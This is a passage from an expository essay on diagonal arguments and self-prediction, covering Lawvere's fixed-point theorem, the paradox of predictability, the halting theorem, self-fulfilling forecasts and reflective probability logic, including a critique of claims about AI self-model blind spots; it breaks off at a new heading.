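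The contrapositive of the theorem gives an impossibility result. If Y contains only yes and no, the function "not" swaps them and has no fixed point, so some yes/no function of the system's states must be missing from the table. One such function is the reversed diagonal g from the proof.

If we also allow the answer "don't know", the table still leaves out a function. We can let α turn yes into no, and turn both no and "don't know" into yes, which again changes every answer. Yanofsky uses this function to analyse a stronger version of the liar paradox, in which a sentence calls itself false or meaningless. Any set with at least two answers has a function without a fixed point. Higuchi concludes that a table of this kind can contain every function from T to Y only if Y has exactly one member, in which case the system gives the same answer to everything.

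### Four results from one scheme

| | The items in T | f(s, t) is yes if | The missing row | What the proof rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cantor | Members of any set | *s* is in the subset assigned to *t* | Members outside their own subset | Assigning every subset to some member |
| Russell | Sets | *s* is a member of *t* | Sets that are not members of themselves | A set of all those sets |
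| Turing | Programs | Program *t* stops when given the text of *s* | Programs that never stop on their own text | A program that decides which programs stop |
| Tarski | Formulas of arithmetic with one gap | *t* is true of the code number of *s* | Formulas that are not true of their own code number | A formula of arithmetic that defines truth in arithmetic |

Russell's case is usually called a paradox, because the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to both be and not be a member of itself. Yanofsky thinks there are no paradoxes here, only limitations. A village barber who shaves exactly those villagers who don't shave themselves leads to the same contradiction, so we conclude that no such village exists. Yanofsky likewise concludes that Russell's set doesn't exist, and remarks that people find this more disheartening than the village's nonexistence.

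The missing row is of little interest in itself, so Turing's and Tarski's results need another step, which shows that a far more useful ability would let us construct it. If a program could decide which programs stop, we could write a program that stops on exactly those program texts that never stop when run on themselves. Its row would be the missing one, so no program can decide which programs stop. Similarly, a formula that defined truth in arithmetic would let us write a formula for Tarski's missing row, so no formula in arithmetic can define truth in arithmetic.

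Lawvere obtains a version of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem from Tarski's result. A theory of arithmetic can contain a formula that picks out its provable sentences. If such a theory were consistent and proved or refuted every sentence, that formula would define truth, which Tarski's argument rules out. So a consistent theory of this kind can neither prove nor refute some sentences.

Besides applying the scheme, these proofs must show that numbers can code formulas and that arithmetic can describe substituting a number for a formula's free variable. Yanofsky's derivation for arithmetic treats two formulas as the same if the theory proves them equivalent. Higuchi shows that this requires care, because equivalent formulas can have different code numbers, so a statement about the code number can be true for one and false for the other. Higuchi avoids the problem by working with the codes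 directly, and adds that Gödel's second theorem needs arguments beyond the basic scheme.

### When "do the opposite" has a fixed point

The theorem can also be applied in the forward direction, as Yanofsky does to derive Kleene's recursion theorem. In the form used here, for any computable method *h* that turns program texts into program texts, there is a program *e* that computes the same function as its altered version h(e), although the two texts usually differ. For example, if *h* adds 1 to each program's code number, then some two programs with consecutive code numbers compute the same function.

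Now let *h* turn each program into its opposite, which runs the original, waits for its answer, and returns no if the answer is yes and yes otherwise. By the theorem, some program *e* computes the same function as its opposite. But whenever a program answers, its opposite gives a different answer, so *e* never answers anything.

We could remove the fixed point at "don't know" by changing that answer to yes. We can't do the same when a program runs forever, because no program can tell in general whether another will never answer or is just slow.

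This is why a universal machine can exist. It computes a table whose rows include every function that a program can compute, even the machine's own, but some of the entries are blank. Higuchi shows that the blanks are unavoidable. If a program filled in every entry with yes or no, another program could compute the reversed diagonal, also without blanks, and that function's row would be missing from the table.

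Another way to represent everything is to limit which functions count. In one of Higuchi's examples, a state is a set of whole numbers, and each number codes an instruction of the form "once the input contains these items, output this number". In the state {14, 98}, 14 codes "always output 4" and 98 codes "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". Given the input {1}, this state produces {4}, and given {1, 2}, it produces {4, 7}. A state can also be its own input, and {14, 98} applied to itself produces {4} because it contains neither 1 nor 2.

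A function is permitted if every output depends on only finitely many items of input and adding input never removes an output. Every permitted function has a state that represents it, so the model has no gaps of the kind Cantor found. The function "output exactly the numbers missing from the input" is not permitted, because adding a number to the input would remove it from the output.

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler proved a similar result about two players in a game who have beliefs about each other's beliefs. They showed that no model of the players can have, for every property of one player's states expressible in first-order logic, a state in which the other player considers exactly the states with that property possible. They also built a model that does this for properties expressed without "not". Abramsky and Zvesper explain that logics without negation can avoid the paradox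 because all their operations preserve order, and such operations have fixed points in a suitable setting.

### What the theorem requires of a self-model

The theorem rules out a complete self-model if completeness requires a row for every function on T, the model can be applied to itself, and some permitted map of the answers has no fixed point. The first condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because, as Yanofsky and Higuchi both note, the proof uses only the row for the function g. A model that has to include g is therefore impossible even if it lacks many other functions.

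Most working self-models don't need anything like a table of answers that contains every possible row. A robot's record of its arm length is a single number, and Tally's printout of its forty instructions is the same whatever its three bits contain. Tally has 320 possible situations, so there are 2³²⁰ yes/no patterns over them, a number with 97 digits. Counting alone shows that 320 rows can't contain them all.

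When a model is applied to itself, the same state both gives the answers and is what they are about. Roberts finds that the proof needs hardly any structure beyond a way to duplicate an input. *The No Barber Principle* (2026) describes formal languages that have no general copying operation. These languages can't form the expression f(s, s) without extra structure, because it uses *s* twice, so the standard contradiction doesn't arise. The proof therefore can't rule out a complete self-model in such a language, though this doesn't show that one is possible.

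Self-application is less essential than it looks, however. Yanofsky points out that the changed entries needn't lie on the diagonal, as long as every row has at least one. In the three-state table, we can reverse the answer about state 2 in the first row, state 3 in the second and state 1 in the third. All three answers were no, so the new pattern is yes, yes, yes, which is also missing. We found it without using any answer the device gives about the state it is in. Yanofsky leaves open whether self-reference plays a role in these theorems.

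The fixed-point requirement fails if the system may leave some questions unanswered and only programs can alter its answers. It also fails in Higuchi's example with instructions, which excludes "not" from the start.

### Whether every self-model has a blind spot

*Representational Incompleteness*, a Reflexive Reality post by the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack, applies the backward reading to every self-model of a very general form. In Spivack's notation, the model gives a representation s(a)(a′) for each pair of states *a* and *a′*. If *f* is a function without a fixed point, the function that takes *a* to f(s(a)(a)) is never a row of the model. Spivack concludes that neural networks, minds and organisations all have a permanent blind spot, and that this limits how far anyone can interpret an AI system.

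The mathematics is correct. It is the argument we have already gone through, and Spivack checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. But as Higuchi observes, a machine-checked proof establishes only the exact statement checked, under its assumptions. This proof doesn't establish whether an AI system's reports about itself form a table of this kind, or whether anyone needs them to include the missing row.

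Spivack also calls the result "strictly more general" than Lawvere's because it doesn't assume a cartesian closed category, which has objects that play the role of sets of functions. Lawvere had already pointed out in his original paper that the argument doesn't need this assumption, and stated a version that requires only a way of forming pairs. Roberts later weakened even that requirement.

More importantly, the function that Spivack's theorem identifies as missing can be one that the system's user doesn't want. Suppose our device becomes perfectly accurate. States 2 and 3 drain the battery and state 1 doesn't, so in every state the device answers no, yes, yes about states 1, 2 and 3. The diagonal is then also no, yes, yes, and reversing it gives yes, no, no. This is the missing function, and it is wrong about every state. A self-model that always gives the right answer is therefore still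 incomplete in this sense.

Yes, no, no is also the right answer to whether each state *spares* the battery, and the device can answer that question too if we give it a second display. For any particular pattern, we can build a table that contains it, so every function can be represented in some self-model. The theorem rules out a single table that contains all the patterns.

The missing function matters when a system has to answer questions about its own answers. Suppose the device must reply yes or no to "Is your answer to this question no?" Either reply would be wrong, so the device fails on a question that someone actually asked. Turing's result matters for a different reason, because a program that could decide which programs stop would be very useful. To show that a missing function matters, one must therefore find either a question the system has to answer or a useful ability that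 would let someone construct that function.

Reflexive Reality's *Scaling Doesn’t Fix the Self-Model Problem* doesn't supply this step for AI systems. Spivack argues that making a model larger only moves its blind spot, and that a model's step-by-step reasoning about itself must leave something out. The first claim is true but isn't very informative, because a larger model can include the function the smaller one lacked. The second doesn't follow unless the reasoning needed to include what it left out.

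According to Spivack, people or systems that analyse a model from outside don't face the same barrier. But we found the missing pattern yes, yes, yes without using the diagonal, so that argument didn't depend on the device describing itself. If a second three-state device answered questions about the first, its table would also have only three rows and lack a pattern. To avoid the gap, an outside evaluator needs enough states, in this case at least eight.

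Reflexive Reality's index of papers lists partial models among six ways around the theorem that fail. The theorem does rule them out if we can treat "no answer" as another value and change it to "yes", as we did with "don't know". But if a program has to do the reversing, the theorem doesn't rule them out, because the program that never answers is a fixed point of the reversal.

*Every Mirror Has a Blind Spot* makes a narrower claim that avoids some of these problems. It concerns systems whose output can depend on what their self-model predicts, so a correct prediction must be a fixed point of the system's response. With two possible outputs, there are four ways to respond: always give the first, always give the second, do what the model predicts, or do the opposite. Only the last defeats every prediction. If the four responses are equally likely, then on average a quarter of inputs defeat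 every self-model, however powerful. With *n* possible outputs, the expected share is ((*n* − 1)/*n*)ⁿ, which rises towards about 37% as *n* grows. These figures depend on random responses, and the share is zero for a system that never reacts to its own predictions.

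## Predictions that the predicted system can react to

An election forecast can change who turns out to vote, whereas a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. A system that can react to a prediction of its own behaviour may make the prediction false. A system that predicts itself already has the prediction, so it can react to it. If there is even one question about its own future that the system can't answer correctly, it can't predict itself completely.

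*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) distinguishes external from embedded predictors in a deterministic universe, where the laws and the state at one time fix every later state. An external predictor is outside the universe and calculates the universe's future from perfect knowledge of the laws and of one state. An embedded predictor is part of the universe it predicts, so each of its predictions is an event in that universe, such as a mark on paper.

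A counterpredictive device receives a prediction of its action and does the opposite. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box flashes red when given the prediction "green" and green when given "red". Such a box is deterministic and easy to build. *Free will and the paradox of predictability* (Syrakos, 2024) presents a short computer program that asks the user to predict whether it will choose "true" or "false", and then chooses the other.

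The box raises a puzzle called the paradox of predictability. If the laws and the present state determine which light will flash, a predictor that knew both should be able to name the light. But whichever light the predictor tells the box will flash, the other one flashes.

### From Popper to Rummens and Cuypers

In 1950 the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even in classical physics no predictor can fully predict its own future. Two of his three arguments concern how much a predictor can describe and store about itself. The third uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a computer can't predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of the information it will have by then. Rummens and Cuypers reply that the computer doesn't have to process that question. An improved computer could instead return an error message, which would be easy to predict.

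The brain scientist Donald MacKay applied Popper's idea to people. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács recounts MacKay's example of a person whose brain works as mechanically as a clock, and a computer that predicts the person's decision from complete data about that brain. If someone tells the person the prediction, hearing it changes their brain, so the data are out of date.

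In the 1960s Michael Scriven turned the idea into a contest between two agents, Avoider and Predictor, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. Avoider wants above all to be unpredictable, so Predictor keeps its prediction secret. But Avoider has the same data, laws and computing power, so it repeats Predictor's calculation and then does something else. Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. Rummens and Cuypers object that a machine could play Avoider equally well, and that in a deterministic universe the facts still imply what Avoider will do. In their view, Scriven confused what the facts imply with what someone inside the universe can deduce from them.

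Their own version of the argument is simpler:

1. Someone asks a predictor what another system will do at a later time t₂. The action A is either 0 or 1.
2. The predictor must write down its prediction P at a fixed earlier time t₁. It succeeds if P = A.
3. The other system receives P before t₂.
4. The other system is a counterpredictive device, so A = not-P.
5. To succeed, the predictor therefore needs P = not-P, which is true of neither 0 nor 1.

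None of these steps assumes a limit on the predictor's knowledge, memory or speed, so a stronger predictor would fail too. The last step relies on the same obstacle as in Lawvere's theorem, which is that "not" has no fixed point when the only answers are 0 and 1.

The universe remains fully determined. Suppose the predictor always writes 0 when it can't find a solution. The device then does 1, and everyone, including the predictor, can know this beforehand. But the predictor can't use this knowledge to write a correct prediction, because if it wrote 1, the device would do 0.

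Rummens and Cuypers explain the difference between external and embedded predictors by counting equations and unknowns. An external predictor has three equations and three unknowns: the embedded prediction P, the action A and the external prediction P*. The laws determine P and A, and the external predictor then sets P* equal to A. An embedded predictor also has three equations, but only two unknowns, P and A. The laws already determine both, so it may be impossible to meet the further requirement that they be equal.

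The argument applies only to a predictor whose own prediction reaches the device, so they go too far in describing the action as unpredictable for every possible embedded predictor. A bystander in the same universe can write down the right answer and seal it in an envelope. As Ismael notes, predicting the device is not difficult when somebody else supplies its input.

### When the predictor is also the device

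A system that predicts itself can't hide the prediction from the system it is predicting. Syrakos imagines a computer in an isolated room with a row of falling dominoes and a mechanical arm that can put a block in one of two slots. In the first slot, the block props up the last domino. In the second, it leaves the domino free to fall. The programmers tell the computer to simulate everything in the room, including itself, and to announce its prediction by moving the block. The first slot means "the domino will fall" and the second means "the domino will stand", so whichever prediction the computer announces will be false.

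The simulation runs forward until the arm is about to move, then can't continue because the arm's movement depends on a result that the computer hasn't calculated yet. If the computer assumes that the domino will fall, it calculates that the arm will prop the domino up. If it assumes that the domino will stand, it calculates that the domino will fall. A program that runs itself on its own input, as in Fenner's example, also never gets an answer, but the computer has the further problem that any guess would be wrong.

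Takács considers self-prediction the root of the paradox. In the main example, a man called Peter has a computer that scans his brain and displays his future decision. Reading the display changes his brain, so the prediction may no longer hold. A corrected prediction would change his brain again, and so on. Takács concludes that no physical agent can predict its own future decisions.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because Peter's brain can change without his decision changing. If the display shows that he will order tea, and he likes tea, he will probably still order it. Rummens and Cuypers also describe a "fatalist" mechanism, which always makes the revealed prediction come true. The argument works only if Peter would do the opposite of whatever he read. It therefore rules out complete self-prediction for any system that reads its own predictions and is certain to defy them on at least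 one question.

### Whether more computing time would help

David Lewis and Jane Richardson objected in 1966 that Scriven's two agents may not be able to exist together. How much computing Predictor needs depends on how much Avoider does, and vice versa. For any given Avoider there may be a Predictor with enough time to finish, and for any given Predictor an Avoider with enough time, but no pair in which both can finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to asking which of two people is smarter if each is smarter than everyone else.

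The objection is a good one against Scriven's contest, but the box with two lights doesn't have to calculate anything. It receives the prediction and flashes the other light. Rummens and Cuypers fix the time t₁ so that the device always has time to react. Without a fixed time, a fast enough predictor could wait until it was too late for the device to react, but that would hardly count as prediction.

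In 2023 Victor Gijsbers argued that the paradox can arise even if the prediction is never revealed and the predictor is outside the universe. According to Takács, Gijsbers's argument is that an external predictor also needs a method of calculation. If a device inside the universe can carry out the same method, it can work out the prediction and do the opposite. Gijsbers therefore traces the paradox to Turing's proof that no program can decide which programs stop. Rummens replied that a prediction is a physical event, such as a record in a computer's memory, and that a purely formal result doesn't settle what physical agents can do.

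Syrakos replies more specifically that Turing's result concerns what a program will do over an unlimited time, while the paradox concerns an event at a known time. Suppose the box must flash at noon and tries to compute the external prediction first. It would have to simulate the universe up to noon, including its own simulation, and finish before noon. It can't, so at noon it flashes its default light, the one set for when it has no result. An external predictor with unlimited time can work out which light that is. Gijsbers's argument thus rules out a general method for answering every question about every device, but not an outsider's prediction of what one device will do by noon.

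### What the paradox implies about determinism

Ismael argues that determinism never implied that a perfect embedded predictor could exist. The laws determine a future event only from the total state of the universe. In Newtonian physics, however many past events a predictor knows about, another body somewhere could still change the outcome. The predictor would also have to know that nothing else exists, which local observation cannot establish. In special relativity, nothing travels faster than light, so some influences that will reach us by tomorrow are coming from too far away for anyone here to have detected them today.

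In *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, Garrett and Joaquin (2021) reply that we can resolve the paradox without denying that a perfect predictor could exist. They ask us to imagine someone saying "I correctly predict that you will have eggs for breakfast tomorrow", and adding that the listener will hear this and choose not to. The statement is incoherent whatever the laws of physics are. Syrakos's program supports their reply, because its user can read every line and still can't enter a correct prediction.

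Missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Ismael doesn't claim it is. Ismael calls the other part interference, which occurs when a prediction affects the event it is about. If every way of calculating the event has to take the prediction into account, knowing more about the past won't help.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that a perfect predictor and a working device can't meet in this way, but asks what prevents it. Dorst favours the Humean view that the laws of nature are only patterns in everything that ever happens. Since the device's future action is part of those patterns, an embedded predictor could not know the laws in advance. But the puzzle doesn't seem to require a new account of laws. The predictor that writes 0 by default can know that the device will do 1, and fails only because it can't announce this to the device.

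For Syrakos, the paradox shows only the obvious fact that nobody can make a correct prediction while acting to falsify it. In one of his examples, someone points to an empty square on a sheet of paper and asks you whether, in a few seconds, it will be empty or filled. To answer "empty" you must fill it in, and to answer "filled" you must leave it empty. We wouldn't blame determinism for your failure, and Syrakos is right about that. But complete self-prediction has to cover questions like this one, so even an obvious limit can rule it out.

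Takács draws a much stronger conclusion, that "scientific determinism" contradicts itself and is therefore no obstacle to free will. Popper used this term for the view that a predictor inside the world could in principle calculate any event in advance, to any desired precision. The box refutes that view, but not the claim that the laws and the present state fix the future, which is the claim most people find threatening to free will. As Rummens and Cuypers observe, unpredictability isn't enough for freedom anyway, because a machine that does the opposite of every prediction is unpredictable too.

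### When a published forecast can be right

The box has only two possible outputs, but most reactions to forecasts are a matter of degree. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast, for example of a price, can be correct even when buyers and sellers act on it. This is possible if the forecaster could have predicted correctly in private and knows how people will react, and if the reaction changes smoothly with the forecast and stays within fixed limits.

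For example, suppose a town is voting on whether to build a swimming pool. A pollster publishes a forecast *p* of the share of votes in favour, and r(p) is the share that the pool then receives. The forecast is correct if r(p) = p, so a correct forecast is a fixed point of the reaction. Suppose that some supporters stay at home when they expect to win, so that

r(p) = 0.6 − 0.3*p*.

A forecast of 60% would produce a vote of 42%, and a forecast of 42% would produce a vote of 47.4%. To find the correct forecast, we solve *p* = 0.6 − 0.3*p*, which gives *p* = 0.6/1.3 ≈ 0.46. If the pollster publishes this number, the voters' reaction makes it true. A pollster who wanted the pool could publish a false forecast of 30%, which would raise the vote to 51%.

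Grunberg and Modigliani used a theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer. In one dimension, it states that any continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself has a fixed point. The graph of *r* lies in a square, and the outcome equals the forecast along the square's rising diagonal. The graph can't be below the diagonal at *p* = 0 or above it at *p* = 1, because every share is between 0 and 1. Since the graph is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. The full theorem also covers solid discs, cubes and their counterparts in more dimensions, so it applies to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of ten goods.

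If the reaction jumps, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose commuters can cross a river by bridge or by ferry, and a forecaster publishes the share who will use the bridge. If the forecast is below 0.5, they all expect the bridge to be quiet and use it, so r(p) = 1. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, they all take the ferry, so r(p) = 0. Only a forecast of 0 or 1 could be correct, since those are the only possible outcomes, but a forecast of 0 produces 1 and a forecast of 1 produces 0. The commuters together behave like the box with two lights.

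Small differences between the commuters would make a correct forecast possible again. If the forecasts at which they switch to the ferry are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, the curve falls steeply but without a jump, and a forecast of exactly 0.5 is correct. But the forecaster would have to be extremely precise, because a forecast of 0.495 would send 75% of them over the bridge.

Trial and error may also miss a correct forecast that exists. Suppose a dimmer lamp receives a forecast *p* of its brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets its brightness to 1 − *p*. High forecasts make the lamp dim and low forecasts make it bright, but a forecast of 0.5 is correct. A predictor that starts at 0.2 and replaces each forecast with the resulting brightness will alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. The endless alternation in Syrakos's simulation therefore doesn't by itself show that the computer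 has no correct answer. The computer has none because the domino can only fall or stand, and announcing either result brings about the other.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some reactions allow more than one correct forecast. Suppose a bank publishes a forecast of the share of its customers who will withdraw their savings, and 10% withdraw if the forecast is below 50%, while 90% withdraw otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both correct. Brouwer's theorem doesn't guarantee a fixed point here, because the reaction jumps at 50%, but discontinuous functions can have fixed points too. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer either number, although publishing 90% could ruin the bank.

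A forecast can also make itself true by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a weather forecaster who warns that a midnight tsunami will kill people along the shore. The warning draws sightseers to the shore, and some of them drown.

Ismael thinks decisions resemble self-fulfilling predictions. If we ask a computer what answer it is about to display, whatever it displays will be correct. A person who asks "What will I decide?" is in a similar position, because whatever they decide is the right answer. They don't need to find evidence about the decision first, and can choose the answer whose consequences they prefer. *The Open Universe* uses the same kind of positive interference to explain how an influential analyst's favourable forecast can drive up a share price.

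This gives people a kind of self-prediction that Peter's brain scan doesn't, but it covers only what they decide, not whether they will do it. Ismael admits to being more confident that deciding to raise a hand will raise it than about how much exercise a decision to exercise will produce over a month. Someone who resolves to run every morning immediately knows their resolution, but last month's running record may be a better guide to how often they will run.

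## Computing one's own future: undecidability, time and approximation

Gijsbers pointed out that a device can defy a prediction without being told it, by calculating the prediction itself. This turns the counterpredictive device into a proof that no method of calculation can predict what every program will do.

### No method for every program

The diagonal table has already shown that no program can decide which programs stop. This result, the halting theorem, also has a self-referential proof. Suppose a program called H could decide, for any program text and any input, whether the run would ever stop. Fenner uses Kleene's recursion theorem to refute a closely related program, and the same proof works here. We write a program R that does the following:

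1. R obtains its own text, which the recursion theorem allows.
2. R runs H on that text and on whatever input R received.
3. If H answers "stops", R goes into an endless loop. If H answers "never stops", R stops.

H is wrong about R either way, so H can't exist.

We might instead settle for an H that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. Such an H can't give an answer for R, because both answers would be wrong. R therefore waits forever at step 2 and never stops, a fact that we can work out but H can never output.

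Rice's theorem extends this to other properties of the functions that programs compute, and its proof is similar. Suppose a program D could decide which programs return 7 for at least one input. We choose a program A that does and a program B that never does, then write a third program that obtains its own text and runs D on it. If D answers yes, the third program behaves like B, and if D answers no, it behaves like A, so D is wrong about it either way.

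Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text or about what the program does in a limited number of steps. A program can count its own instructions, and anyone can find out whether it stops within a thousand steps by running it for that many steps.

A system might also try to determine whether a shorter program could do everything it does. No program can decide this in general, and Fenner proves that no program can even list infinitely many programs that are each the shortest for their job. If one could, we could write a program that went through the list until it found a program longer than itself, and then did whatever that program does. The longer program would then not be the shortest for its job.

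### What can still be known about one program

As with Wolpert's universes, the lack of a general method doesn't rule out knowing the answer in a particular case, and many programs can establish that they will stop.

In a programming language whose only loops have the form "repeat this *k* times", with *k* fixed before the loop starts, every program stops. A program in this language can obtain its own text, check that it contains only such loops, and correctly print "I will stop". However, no program in the language can run all the others, because we could then write a program in the same language that computed the reversed diagonal.

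What we can know about a particular program can still depend on which methods of proof we accept. Fenner describes a program that searches all the proofs in a formal system for one that shows the program itself will never stop. If it finds one, it stops. If the system is sound, there is no such proof, because the program would find it and stop, making its conclusion false. So the program runs forever, and the system can't prove that it does.

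We have just shown that this program never stops, but we assumed that the system is sound, which the system can't prove. Adding its soundness as a new axiom would give us a stronger system that can prove the program never stops. We could then write another program that searches for proofs in the stronger system.

### Waiting for a repeated state

Real computers have finite memory, so the halting theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. An observer can decide whether such a machine will stop by waiting and counting, as with Tally and its 320 situations. If everything about the machine that can change fits in *n* bits, and it receives no further input, the wait is at most 2ⁿ steps.

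Counting to 2ⁿ takes about *n* bits, and the machine is already using all its bits. We could add an *n*-bit counter, but the enlarged machine would have 2*n* bits. To apply the same method to the enlarged machine, we would need a second counter, of 2*n* bits, and so on.

But we don't have to apply the same method again. If we build the enlarged machine to stop when the counter is full, we know from its design that it will stop. It can correctly report this about itself without counting anything.

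Waiting is also infeasible for all but the smallest machines. A phone has billions of bits, but even a machine with 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, and going through them at a billion steps per second would take 40 trillion years.

### Whether deciding is the fastest way to know

In practice decisions have deadlines, so we can treat a failure to decide in time as an answer. In *A Turing test for free will*, Lloyd (2013) gives the example of a dog that must fight if it hasn't decided to flee by a certain moment. A decider is any system that receives a yes/no problem and calculates an answer. Lloyd argues that even with a deadline, a decider in general has no faster way to learn its decision than to make it.

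A decider may take at most T steps, where T can depend on the lengths of its text and of the problem. If it hasn't answered after T steps, we count this as a no. A general predictor receives the text of any decider and a problem, and outputs the decider's answer. Such a predictor exists, since a program can simulate the decider for T steps.

Suppose the predictor always finished within T steps. We could then write a decider *g* that takes the text of a decider, runs the predictor to find out what that decider would answer when given its own text, and returns the opposite. Ignoring the step or so that the reversal takes, *g* also finishes within T steps. But when given its own text, *g* would have to return the opposite of what it returns. So any general predictor must sometimes take longer than T steps.

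Lloyd adapted this argument from a 1965 theorem by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, now called the time hierarchy theorem. It states that with sufficiently more time, programs can solve problems that no program can solve within the original limit. The extra time is needed because, for every step of the decider, a simulator has to look up the instruction, carry it out on a stored copy of the decider's state and update its records. According to Lloyd, Hartmanis and Stearns showed that *g* needs at most on the order of T² steps, which is about a million if T is a thousand.

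Lloyd sums up the result for self-prediction: "It is less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself." This is true of step-by-step simulation, but a decision can often be predicted more quickly in other ways. If a decider counts to a billion and then always answers yes, anyone who reads its code can predict the answer immediately.

Lloyd accepts that only some decisions have to be unpredictable, and adds that no method can identify in advance which ones. But Lloyd also claims that predicting people takes, on average, at least as much computation as they use to decide. The proof doesn't support this, because it shows only that every general predictor is slow in some cases. One of Lloyd's own anecdotes suggests the opposite. Lloyd would study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time, but Lloyd's wife already knew that the order would be the same half plate of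 chile rellenos as always.

The theorem also concerns the number of steps a computation takes, not the number of seconds. Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than the brain works, and so predicts a decision before the person makes it. The proof doesn't rule this out. People can't predict their own decisions this way, because the simulation would have to run on the brain that is making the decision.

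Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if their decisions are fully determined, and proposes a test for whether a system is likely to believe that it has free will. The system asks itself whether it makes decisions, whether it does so by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether it can at least partly simulate itself, and whether it can predict its own decisions. Lloyd writes that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. That follows if the last question is about every possible decision, but not if it is only about a particular decision, such as what to eat for lunch.

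### Certifying one step at a time

Sung (2026), in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*, concludes that a machine limited to T steps can't decide whether it will itself stop within T steps, because simulating a machine takes longer than running it. Sung argues this first for an arbitrary machine, which one has to follow for T steps before answering, and then applies it to a machine that examines itself.

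The time hierarchy argument rules out a machine that always answers within a time limit and is right about all machines with the same limit. It doesn't rule out a machine that correctly predicts its own behavior, because there may be a shortcut for that particular machine. For example, if a machine only prints "I will stop within ten steps" and then stops, its prediction is correct even though it never simulated anything.

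Sung's account of what happens as the limit grows doesn't depend on this claim. Sung describes a record with one entry for each step of a machine's run. An entry is 0 if the machine hasn't stopped by that step, 1 if it has, and blank if nobody has worked it out. Each stage fills in one more entry. For a machine that stops at step 3, the record after four stages is 0, 0, 0, 1, and every later entry will also be 1.

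No finite record is final, because the next stage always adds another entry. The only fixed point, meaning a record that a further stage leaves unchanged, is the infinite record with every entry filled in. If the machine stops, a 1 appears after finitely many stages, but if it never stops, every stage adds another 0 and no stage shows that the zeros will continue. An outside observer would have to keep the same record, so the difficulty isn't specific to machines that examine themselves.

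### Probabilities instead of yes and no

A system that can't always work out what it will do might still be able to give good probabilities. Lloyd cites encouraging findings. Any method for predicting whether programs stop must fail on some of them, but better methods can fail less often, and few short programs run for a very long time before stopping. Probabilities also help because, as with the dimmer lamp, replacing p with 1 − p leaves one half unchanged.

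Ordinary probability theory requires a *coherent* assignment of probabilities, which gives 1 to every statement that the axioms prove and 0 to every statement that they refute, and follows the usual rules for the rest. However, according to *Inductive Coherence* (2016), no program can calculate coherent probabilities for all statements about computations.

We can prove this with another self-referring program. Suppose some program could calculate coherent probabilities to any accuracy. We write a program R that obtains its own text and calculates the probability of "R prints yes" to within 0.1. If the result is 0.5 or more, R prints no, and otherwise it prints yes. Since R stops, we can prove in arithmetic what it prints by going through its steps. If R prints yes, the probability must be 1, but R only prints yes if the probability is below 0.6. If R prints no, the probability must be 0,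 but R only prints no if the probability is at least 0.4.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, found the same conflict when they looked for a theory of scientific reasoning. They wanted a program to be able to calculate probabilities for hypotheses in a language that includes arithmetic. In an influential framework from 1982, every truth of arithmetic has probability 1. If a formula of arithmetic could define those probabilities, it could also define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. In the most natural weaker framework that Mercier and colleagues found, a formula can define the probabilities, but still no program can calculate them.

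If we give up the demand that a program can calculate the probabilities, a language can describe its own probabilities even though it can't define its own truth. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed this at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published an excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). They add a symbol P to the language for the probabilities of its own sentences, and require that

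if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

In words, if a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does.

To see how this handles paradoxes, let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.3". If P(G) were below 0.3, say 0.2, the system would be certain that P(G) is between 0.1 and 0.25. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 0.3, say 0.5, the system would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly 0.3. The system is then certain that P(G) is between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it assigns a probability of only 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3. It therefore knows P(G) to any accuracy but not exactly.

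Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a minimal set of axioms becomes inconsistent if we add the rule that whoever is certain of something is certain of being certain of it. Take a sentence that is true exactly if the system isn't certain of it. If the system were certain of the sentence, the new rule would make it certain of being certain, and therefore certain that the sentence is false. So the system can't be certain of the sentence. But this argument proves the sentence from the axioms, and the system has to be certain of whatever its axioms prove, so it must be certain of the sentence after all, which is a contradiction.

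Christiano and his co-authors' system has other drawbacks. Their proof uses a relative of Brouwer's theorem to show that suitable probabilities exist, but it doesn't give a way to find them. The system is also wrong about numbers, in a sense. It assigns probability 0.3 to P(G) being below 0.3 by less than a tenth, a hundredth, a thousandth and so on. A gap that small exists only if some "number" is larger than every ordinary whole number. An Alignment Forum post, *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, proves that every such system assigns probability 1, not just 0.3, to worlds with these extra numbers.

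Another post on the same forum, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that such a system must also assign probability zero to the combination of its own coherence and a general statement of the rule about P.

### Oracles that answer at random

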